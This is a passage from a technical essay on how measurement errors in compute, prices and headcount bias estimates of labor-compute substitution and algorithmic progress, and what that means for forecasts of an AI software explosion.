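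Another reader noticed the same gap. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $30 million, yet OpenAI is known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the gap changes only the intercept as long as it doesn't vary with w/p, but added that it should still make readers less certain of the estimates. The point about the intercept applies whether the gap is a factor of two or 28.

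If k, the ratio of measured to true compute, changed over the years, it would bias the estimate of σ. Suppose that measured compute grows d log points a year faster than true compute, while ln(w/p) rises steadily by h log points a year. The estimate of σ is then too high by d/h. If h is 50, an error of 10 log points a year raises the estimate by 0.2. The estimate is also 0.2 too high if k rises by 0.2% whenever w/p rises by 1%. The regression can't distinguish an error that grows over time from one that follows prices, because the price of compute falls over the same years.

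The estimate of 2.58 would fall to one if measured compute grew 79 log points a year faster than actual compute. Research compute would then have more than halved every year relative to final training runs. OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research compute per dollar of final runs in 2024, so it would have had to spend over $5,000 per dollar in 2016, which is not credible. The estimate of 1.49 for the years from 2020 is easier to overturn. An error of 24 log points a year would bring it down to one, and the ratio of research compute to final runs would have to fall only 2.6-fold in four years.

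The ratio may have risen instead, which would make σ higher than the estimates. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, although their three companies don't clearly fit this pattern. If they are right, a company that catches up has to do more of its own exploring. Recent events at OpenAI also suggest a rise. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but GPT-5 broke this pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Yet OpenAI's total compute budget grew from around $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* implies the 2025 figure, since it puts the 2026 budget at about $50 billion, roughly three times that of 2025. If a modeler extended the regression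 to 2025 and kept the one-third assumption, OpenAI's research compute could appear to have fallen that year even though it probably rose.

### How headcount determines the experiments estimate

In the experiments version, a fixed ratio has a stranger effect. Put C = T/3 into its equation:

ln T − ln 3 − ln L = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

Now ln T cancels, apart from the part multiplied by σ, and the equation becomes

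ln L = σ ln(pT/w) + constant

Research compute no longer appears in the equation, which relates a company's headcount to the cost of its training runs measured in years of pay. The number of near-frontier experiments, which the regression is supposed to compare with labor, is x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this problem and warn that the experiments estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

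Their estimate of −0.10 therefore describes staff numbers. For a given amount of training compute, a company facing a 10% higher wage relative to the price of compute had about 1% more employees. The close fit of this version (an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for raw compute) is not evidence for it, because ln T is on both sides of the regression.

The estimate of σ would change if the number of experiments had really changed. In the earlier example, headcount grew by 40 log points a year and the relative cost of an experiment by 120. If the number of experiments also grew by 20 log points a year, experiments per employee fell by only 20, and σ is 0.17 instead of 0.33. If it shrank by 20, σ is 0.5. With these trends, labor and experiments would be substitutes only if the number of experiments more than halved every year, so the conclusion that they are complements holds even if that number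 changes considerably.

Random errors in T can distort the estimate more. They weaken the measured relationship between headcount and training compute. Because w/p rises along with T, the regression attributes part of T's effect to w/p, whose coefficient is the estimate of σ. In the example, T rises 3.4% for each 1% rise in w/p. If errors account for a share e of the variation in ln T that w/p doesn't explain, the estimate becomes σ(1 − 3.4e). The estimate is close to zero when e is 0.3, whether the true σ is 0.5, 1 or 2.5, and negative when e is 0.35.

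Errors of that size are plausible. Even Epoch AI's confident estimates have a 90% range that spans a factor of three in either direction, and repeating last year's figure when a company released nothing adds further error. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that labor can't replace experiments, or only that the compute data are noisy.

This also weakens an argument by Whitfill and Wu against the raw-compute version. They reason that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But measured research compute is a third of measured training compute, so any error in one is also in the other. Adding training compute could then change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct.

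### Random errors in the price of compute

So far we have assumed that the modeler's price of compute is either correct or wrong by a constant factor. Suppose instead that it is too high in some years and too low in others, at random. The effect on the estimate of σ depends on how the modeler measured compute.

If the recorded price of compute in some year is half the true price, the recorded ratio w/p is twice the true ratio. If the compute figure comes from an independent source, the error doesn't affect it. On a graph of ln(C/L) against ln(w/p), that year's point then moves right by ln 2 but not up or down. Many such errors, in both directions, spread the points out horizontally and flatten the line fitted through them.

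If the modeler instead calculates compute by dividing spending by the price, underestimating the price by half also doubles the compute figure. A company that spent $10 million at $1 a unit bought 10 million units, but a modeler who thinks the price was 50 cents records 20 million. The data point moves right and up by equal amounts, ln 2, along a line with a slope of one. Many such errors pull the fitted slope toward one.

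Let v be the variance of the error in ln(w/p) divided by the variance of the true ln(w/p). In a large sample the estimates are

σ/(1+v) if compute is independent of the price

(σ+v)/(1+v) if compute is spending divided by the same price

Statisticians call the pull toward zero attenuation. The pull toward one is a form of division bias. With v at one quarter, the results are:

| Error in the price | Estimate if σ is 2.5 | Estimate if σ is 0.5 |
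|---|---|---|
| None, or the same factor every year | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Random, with compute measured independently | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Random, with compute calculated from spending | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Division bias makes the estimate a weighted average of σ and one, so it can't move the estimate across one. Attenuation can only lower the estimate, so it can make substitutes look like complements but not the reverse. With v at one quarter, for example, it would turn a true σ of 1.2 into 0.96. If labor and compute are really complements, then, neither kind of random price error can explain a large-sample estimate of 2.58.

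Price errors bias the estimate of σ more in the experiments version, because the regression there can use only the part of ln(w/p) that doesn't move with ln T. If training compute explains 90% of the variance in the true price ratio, an error variance equal to a quarter of that ratio's total variance is 2.5 times the variance that remains. Attenuation then reduces a true σ of 2.5 to 0.71, which is below one although the true value is above it, and a true σ of 0.5 to 0.14.

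### Division bias in labor economics

The name comes from research on working hours. Borjas (1980), in *The Relationship Between Wages and Weekly Hours of Work*, examined why studies kept finding that men with higher wages worked slightly fewer hours. Most of these studies calculated the wage by dividing earnings by hours. Someone who overstates their hours then appears to work more and earn less per hour, which creates a negative relationship even if none exists. Borjas showed that the estimate is a weighted average of the true elasticity and minus one. For compute, the estimate is biased toward plus one, because too low a price raises both variables.

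In a survey of 1,561 American men who worked no overtime, Borjas found an elasticity of −0.038. For men who reported an hourly wage, which didn't have to be calculated by dividing earnings by hours, the elasticity was 0.066, though not statistically significant. For men who reported weekly earnings, it was −0.104.

The survey also asked about both usual hours and hours worked last week. Borjas calculated the wage with one measure and used the other as the outcome, so the two variables no longer shared an error. Both resulting estimates were slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The wage still contained errors, so the estimates were still biased somewhat toward zero.

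### Which errors are in the AI data

Whitfill and Wu take their compute figures from Epoch AI's estimates for individual models and their prices separately from rental rates. Random errors in the price of compute should therefore bias their estimates of substitution between labor and compute toward zero. But Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from the type and number of chips, so assuming the wrong chip for both compute and price would produce related errors in the two.

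For DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, the wage is payroll divided by headcount, and the same headcount is the denominator of compute per employee (C/L). If headcount is 20% too high, the wage and compute per employee are both too low by the same factor. This division bias affects up to 13 of the 27 company-years. For the remaining years, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job postings, visa records and salary websites, and errors in those figures bias the estimate toward zero.

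Both errors make a σ above one look smaller than it is. If v were one quarter, a measured 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of 3.2 with attenuation alone, or 3.0 with division bias alone. The local-wage row of the table is rough evidence of how large the errors are. Predicting w/p from the general level of skilled wages in each company's area removes random error in the company's own figures, if that error is unrelated to local wages. The estimate then rises from 2.58 to 2.77, which is consistent with attenuation alone and a v of about 0.07. But the difference is smaller than either standard error, so it may be due to chance.

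Division bias could become more important as companies publish accounts. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, reported that Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Denain and Wu had hoped for such filings because their research most lacks reliable data on compute spending. But accounts report spending in dollars, so a modeler has to divide by a price to get operations. Borjas's remedy would also work here. The modeler could use one price series, such as contract prices, to convert spending and another, such as cloud rental rates, in the regression. If the two series had unrelated errors, only attenuation would remain.

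Price errors can also change over time. The authors agreed in the online discussion that large buyers may get bulk discounts that list prices don't show. If discounts deepened by 5 log points a year, the true price ratio in the example grew by 55 log points instead of 50, and σ is 2.4 instead of 2.6.

### An adjusted price that puts σ below one

Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one of the raw-compute estimates is 0.89. Taken literally, that estimate implies that labor and compute are complements, but its standard error is 0.12, so the true value could easily be one.

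This check assumes that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The relevant input is then compute adjusted for software efficiency, AC, and its price is p/A. Wages grow much faster relative to this adjusted price than relative to p, so the slope falls.

However, cost minimization with AC as the input gives

ln(AC/L) = σ ln(Aw/p) + constant

so A belongs on both sides. Whitfill and Wu describe changing only the price. If they left the compute figures alone, a rough correction is possible by treating every series as a steady trend. For the slope to fall from 2.58 to 0.89, A must have grown 1.9 times as fast as w/p. Adding 1.9 to both the numerator and the denominator of 2.58/1 gives 4.48/2.9, or about 1.5. Labor and compute are then substitutes again, provided that the assumed growth of A is correct, which is harder to check than a rental price. The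 experiments version avoids the issue because A cancels from C/T.

### Simultaneity and a changing σ

Even with perfect data, the slope would equal σ only if differences in prices caused the differences in compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a general advance in research methods, which might raise wages by making skilled researchers more valuable and also let each of them use more compute. In the regression, the extra compute would look like a response to higher wages. Economists call this problem endogeneity, or simultaneity when each variable affects the other. AI companies' demand for chips could also raise the price of compute in the years when they use the most, which would lower the estimate.

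Whitfill and Wu used local wages to try to solve this problem. They argue that pay in a company's area affects its choices only by changing the relative cost of labor. The results were similar, but the method is weaker in the experiments version, where local wages predict w/p much less well once the regression includes training compute (the F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, falls from 125 to 9.9). Local wages also tend to rise over time, as does compute per employee, so the effect of any other cause with the same trend can look like an effect of wages. Whitfill and Wu say that much of the variation in their data comes from companies scaling up training compute over the years.

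A reader raised a more basic objection, that AI companies may not be minimizing costs as the model assumes. Some of their compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not be priced at market rates. The main cost of hiring may be the time spent training and managing new staff rather than their wages. Companies may also buy compute to earn revenue, or to stockpile it for when AI can do the research. The authors accepted that such costs could bias σ, especially if those costs had changed over time, and suggested including the previous year's headcount in the regression as a partial remedy.

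The same reader doubted that σ is constant, since the industry is far larger than it was a decade ago and an explosion would make it larger still. The authors agreed that it might not be. They noted that if σ falls as AI labor grows, a software takeoff could begin and then stall once σ drops below one. The estimate of σ is 1.49 for the years from 2020 and 2.58 for the whole period, which is consistent with a falling σ, but the standard errors are too large to tell whether σ fell.

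Whitfill also acknowledged that the model treats all labor as identical in skill and speed. The companies in the data could hire more people, but not people who think 30 times as fast, so their choices are weak evidence about whether such workers could manage with less compute.

An experiment would avoid several of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve algorithms. Because these budgets wouldn't depend on prices, neither simultaneity nor errors in prices could distort the comparison. But only a few companies have enough compute to run such an experiment at the frontier. That scale matters because the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 differ in whether they account for the need for frontier-scale experiments.

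## Measuring algorithmic progress when errors grow with time or scale

Every estimate of r, the returns to software research, depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and most of the calculations so far have assumed that efficiency triples each year, a gain of 110 log points. Researchers don't observe efficiency directly, so they take the growth in AI capabilities and subtract what the growth in training compute would have achieved on its own. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the growth in output that capital and labor don't explain, which economists use to measure technology. Any error in the measured growth of the inputs also becomes part of the residual.

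Let T be training compute and Q capability, and suppose that 1% more effective compute, AT, raises capability by s percent. Then

g_Q = s(g_A + g_T), so g_A = g_Q/s − g_T

If measured compute grows 20 log points a year faster than true compute, estimated efficiency growth is 20 log points a year too low. A constant error does not change g_T, so it does not affect this estimate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this formula with METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. It estimates s at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which has models of several sizes trained by the same methods. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 119 log points a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 262 log points a year for effective compute. If training compute accounts for 135 of those (nearly fourfold growth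 a year), software accounts for the other 127, which matches the paper's estimate of a 3.5-fold yearly gain.

An error in g_T does not change the growth of effective compute, because the error in g_A offsets it. The error therefore does not affect forecasts in which hardware and software both continue their trends, but it does affect forecasts with fixed hardware, which depend on how much of the past growth came from software.

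### Published estimates

For two years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted an equation in which a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as the model and its training data get larger. The equation also includes two productivity factors, one for model size and one for data, that each grow at a constant rate per year. From this they estimated that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.

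Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress from capability scores instead. They combined 38 benchmarks into the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and used three Llama families to estimate the slope of scores against log training compute. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and about 0.30 remained after they subtracted the effect of compute. Dividing 0.30 by the slope, 0.168, gives algorithmic progress of 177 log points a year, or a sixfold gain.

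*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress as tenfold. This estimate covers every stage of training, including the post-training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 language-model study | Loss, model size, data and date | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
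| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scores and compute | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons and compute | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on earlier estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites three figures that agree much better: the 2024 study's, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and the threefold gain that *The Price of Progress* inferred from the prices charged for using models. But those prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, so they are a poor check on estimates of the compute needed to train one.

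Much of the uncertainty comes from s, the response of capability to compute. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold gain a year with the slope from the Llama 2 family and a 20-fold gain with the slope from Llama 3.1. The difference is 161 log points a year, far more than any plausible error in the growth of compute. They find the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but have no strong reason to exclude it.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a related problem with the 2024 study. The study assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time, but algorithms differ, and companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good theirs are. If companies with better algorithms use more data, the study attributes gains from algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it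 overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 study overestimated algorithmic progress. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, while the study estimated 0.04. This would make the study's growth rate roughly nine times too high, and a threefold gain a year would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

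Another method avoids s by comparing models of equal capability. Errors in the figures for a single model can distort its results, especially over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. If the compute estimate for one of the two models were wrong by a factor of three, the yearly rate would be wrong by a factor of 3^12, or about 530,000. Over a five-year gap, the same error would change the yearly rate by only about 25%.

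### Why drift is worse than a constant error

Suppose that software, research compute and research staff all grow by 110 log points a year, and that compute makes up half of research spending. The true value of r is then one. An error that grows by 20 log points a year reaches a factor of 2.7 after five years, so the table compares it with a constant error of that size:

| Error in measured compute | Growth of efficiency | Growth of research effort | r |
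|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 times too high at every date | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |
| Overstatement grows by 20 log points a year | 90 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Understatement grows by 20 log points a year | 130 | 100 | 1.30 |

Someone who checked only the final year's compute would find the same mistake in the second and third rows. Yet the constant error is harmless, while the drift changes r twice, by lowering the growth of efficiency and raising the growth of research effort. If S is compute's share of research spending and d is the yearly drift, measured r is

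(g_A − d)/(g_R + S d)

If efficiency still grows by 110 log points a year and the true r is 1.2, Forethought's median, a drift of 12 log points a year is enough to lower the measured r to one. Over five years, that drift adds up to less than a factor of two, which is within the range Epoch AI gives even for its confident estimates of a single model's compute.

The growth rate of training compute is uncertain by about this much. Cunningham and colleagues cite fourfold to fivefold growth a year since 2010, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models. The difference between fourfold and fivefold growth is 22 log points a year.

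Drift also distorts forecasts of what happens when compute grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out an explosion from software alone and makes growth in time horizons proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. To convert dollars into operations, they assume that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate.

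In an example with invented numbers, spending growth falls from 100 log points a year to 30, while compute per dollar keeps growing by 30. Total compute growth falls from 130 to 60, and horizons then grow at 46% of their former rate. A modeler who believes that compute per dollar grows by 50 sees total growth fall from 150 to 80 and forecasts 53% instead. This growing error makes the modeler underestimate the slowdown, which a constant error in compute per dollar could not do.

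### Where drift could come from

Four changes in how companies train AI could make the error in measured compute drift. Published evidence establishes that the changes are possible or under way but seldom gives their size, so the changes in this table are invented. Each takes place over five years, and the true value of r is again one:

| Change that the modeler misses | Error in growth, log points a year | Measured r |
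|---|---|---|
| Utilization falls from 40% to 30% | +6 for all compute | 0.92 |
| Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | −14 for all compute | 1.20 |
| Post-training grows from nothing to half of training compute | −14 for training compute | 1.13 |
| Final runs fall from 20% to 10% of research compute | −16 for experiments | 1.08 |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that they had to guess at chips, utilization and prices to convert OpenAI's spending into operations. Utilization would have to fall from 40% to 15% in five years to produce a drift of 20 log points a year on its own.

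Many chips perform twice as many operations per second at lower precision, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The table assumes that the modeler keeps using the 16-bit peak speed and so misses half the operations. A modeler could also overstate compute by counting operations correctly but treating an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one when it contributes less to training. Calculating operations from a model's size and the amount of training text avoids the errors in utilization and peak speed, but requires information that the leading companies rarely publish.

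Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. If modelers miss some of this compute, they will mistake its effect for better software. The same happens with distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", if they leave out the teacher's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, so counting only the student's training makes the method look about 33 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, though outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled.

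*The split between experiments and final runs.* Final runs took only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute at the three companies with published figures, and outsiders don't know how that fraction has changed. If it has fallen, a modeler who estimates experiment compute from final-run compute underestimates the growth of research effort. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use total research compute instead. Their formula overstates the growth of effective compute by only 16 log points out of about 240 if r is one, experiments make up 90% of the total, and experiment compute grows 20 log points a year faster than final-run compute.

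Three of the four changes in the table raise measured r, while falling utilization lowers it. The net drift could have either sign.

An error can also grow with the size of a training run, for instance if chips sit idle more often in larger clusters. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio of measured to true compute by 26%. Measured compute then grows 10% faster than true compute in log terms, at 177 log points a year instead of 161. This can bias the estimate of efficiency growth in either direction, depending on which models s comes from. If s comes from accurately measured models, such as open ones with published sizes and data, efficiency seems to grow by 94 log points a year instead of 110. If s comes from the mismeasured models, it is too low, and efficiency seems to grow by 121.

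### Experiments on the role of scale

So far, we have assumed that a software improvement saves the same percentage of compute in small and large training runs. An early sign that this might be wrong came from image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks.

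Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea on language models. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They first swapped out later improvements, one at a time, from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than half. Together with the Transformer design itself, they cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

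Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. With training compute T, the remaining loss falls as T^(−0.093) for a Transformer and T^(−0.067) for an LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

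Another gain that depends on scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. The 2020 Kaplan scaling rule put most additional compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases model size and data in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

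Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest training runs that year used far more. At that scale, the total efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the findings as pretraining gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

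Epoch AI points out that this estimate extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which stayed below 10^17 FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 times. Those totals are far apart, but they correspond to gains of 1.8 and 2.6 times a year. Researchers have also put much more effort into learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

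Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain grew with compute. Some methods instead become less useful as compute grows. In another study Forethought cites, filtering training data helped small runs but became counterproductive with enough compute.

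When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the reference. For example, if mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with ever more compute, their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming a fixed twofold gain over the latter. The 63% growth continues as long as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything, yet the usual calculation of r would count it as a result of research effort.

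### Constant errors and changing elasticities

A constant error in measured compute doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate of an algorithm's advantage, even when that advantage depends on scale. The Transformer's advantage, for example, follows a power law with an elasticity of 0.39 at every scale. If measured training compute is three times too high at every date, the estimated advantage is too high by a factor of 3^0.39, or about 1.5, but its growth rate is correct.

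The gain from the Chinchilla rule is different because its elasticity rises with compute. With Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the elasticity is 0.13 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.31 at 1.3 × 10^22, and it approaches 0.51 for very large runs. Suppose a company appears to use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP but really uses a third of that. The modeler would then use an elasticity of 0.31 when the true one is 0.28. If compute grows fivefold a year, this overstates the growth of the gain by about 5 log points a year.

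The error matters here because the curve comes from a formula with its own measure of compute, so its level is independent of the company's measurements. If the modeler had fitted the curve to the company's mismeasured runs, the error would have shifted the whole curve by the same factor and the elasticity would be right.

In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker let the elasticity of time horizons with respect to compute fall as compute grows. They use the Llama and Qwen models to estimate how quickly it falls, then apply the resulting curve to OpenAI. With this curve, the slowdown in compute growth delays AI with a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. To place OpenAI on the curve, they assume that a tenth of its research compute goes to training, so an error in that fraction changes the elasticity for every year of the forecast.

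### A model in which progress stalls

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of scale dependence with a toy model. With Q for capability, it is

Q = min(A, T) · T

While training compute T exceeds the software level A, capability is simply AT, the usual formula. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², and better software achieves nothing until compute grows. With hardware fixed, progress therefore stalls when A reaches T, after

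ln(T/A)/g_A

years of steady software growth. This comparison between A and T makes the date of the stall sensitive to a constant error. The sensitivity is greater if the modeler calculates A as Q/T, because overstating T then understates A by the same factor. In this invented example, software improves threefold a year:

| | True compute | Compute measured three times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, T | 1,000 | 3,000 |
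| Capability today, Q | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Software level, A = Q/T | 100 | 33 |
| Further gain in capability before the stall | 10 times | 90 times |
| Time until the stall | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |

The forecast is two years too late (2 ln k/g_A), and the ceiling on capability is too high by a factor of nine (k²). If the modeler had an independent measure of A, the forecast would be one year too late. If the modeler underestimated compute by a factor of three, the forecast would put the stall only five weeks away. If automated research made software grow ten times as fast, the two-year error would shrink to about ten weeks, but the error in the ceiling would stay the same.

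Refitting the model to past progress can't correct the mistake, because as long as T is larger than A, the data follow Q = AT and contain no information about where the limit lies. Compute has been growing by about 161 log points a year and estimated software efficiency by about 110, so the limit would have moved further away each year. The limit would begin to matter only when compute growth slowed or stopped, as it does in models of a software explosion.

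If A had already passed T, capability would be T², and dividing it by T to measure efficiency would give T. Measured efficiency would then grow exactly as fast as training compute, and the modeler would mistake the effect of larger training runs for better software.

### Whether companies found these methods because they were scaling

The experiments cover what researchers discovered while compute was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain the pattern. Companies that expected to have more compute each year had good reason to look for methods that work best in large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research moves toward what is profitable. With compute fixed, researchers might instead find ways to get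 more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. In the toy model, the limit on useful software would then rise as research progressed, and the stall might never happen.

Ho is skeptical that large gains are available without more training compute, and asks why researchers haven't already found them. The argument about incentives partly explains this for the leading companies, but not for academic labs, which have always been short of compute. Those labs may have lacked the people and money to find such gains.

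Forethought argues that scale dependence could make fixed-compute progress either slower or faster than expected. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it compares efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025 in two cases. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain is 21,400-fold, and efficiency doubles every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, almost all of it from the switch to Transformers, and efficiency doubles every 13 months. That suggests slower progress once compute stops growing. But if each new scale of compute makes new methods worth discovering, an explosion that began at 10^32 FLOP might yield many methods that today's researchers can't use, and past progress would be a poor guide to its speed.

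On a logarithmic scale, the gain at constant compute is about half of the gain with growing compute. If that ratio applied to all software progress, r would fall by about half, and even Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models would drop to 0.96. Replacing the threefold yearly gain with Ho's tenfold one roughly doubles r. With research effort tripling each year, the two corrections together give an r of 1.06, too close to one to settle the question.

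The two corrections may not combine so simply, because the evidence on scale covers only pretraining, while the tenfold estimate covers all training. Better data may account for much of the rest. Capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks data improvements explain this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. If gains from data don't depend on scale, they could continue with fixed hardware. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%.
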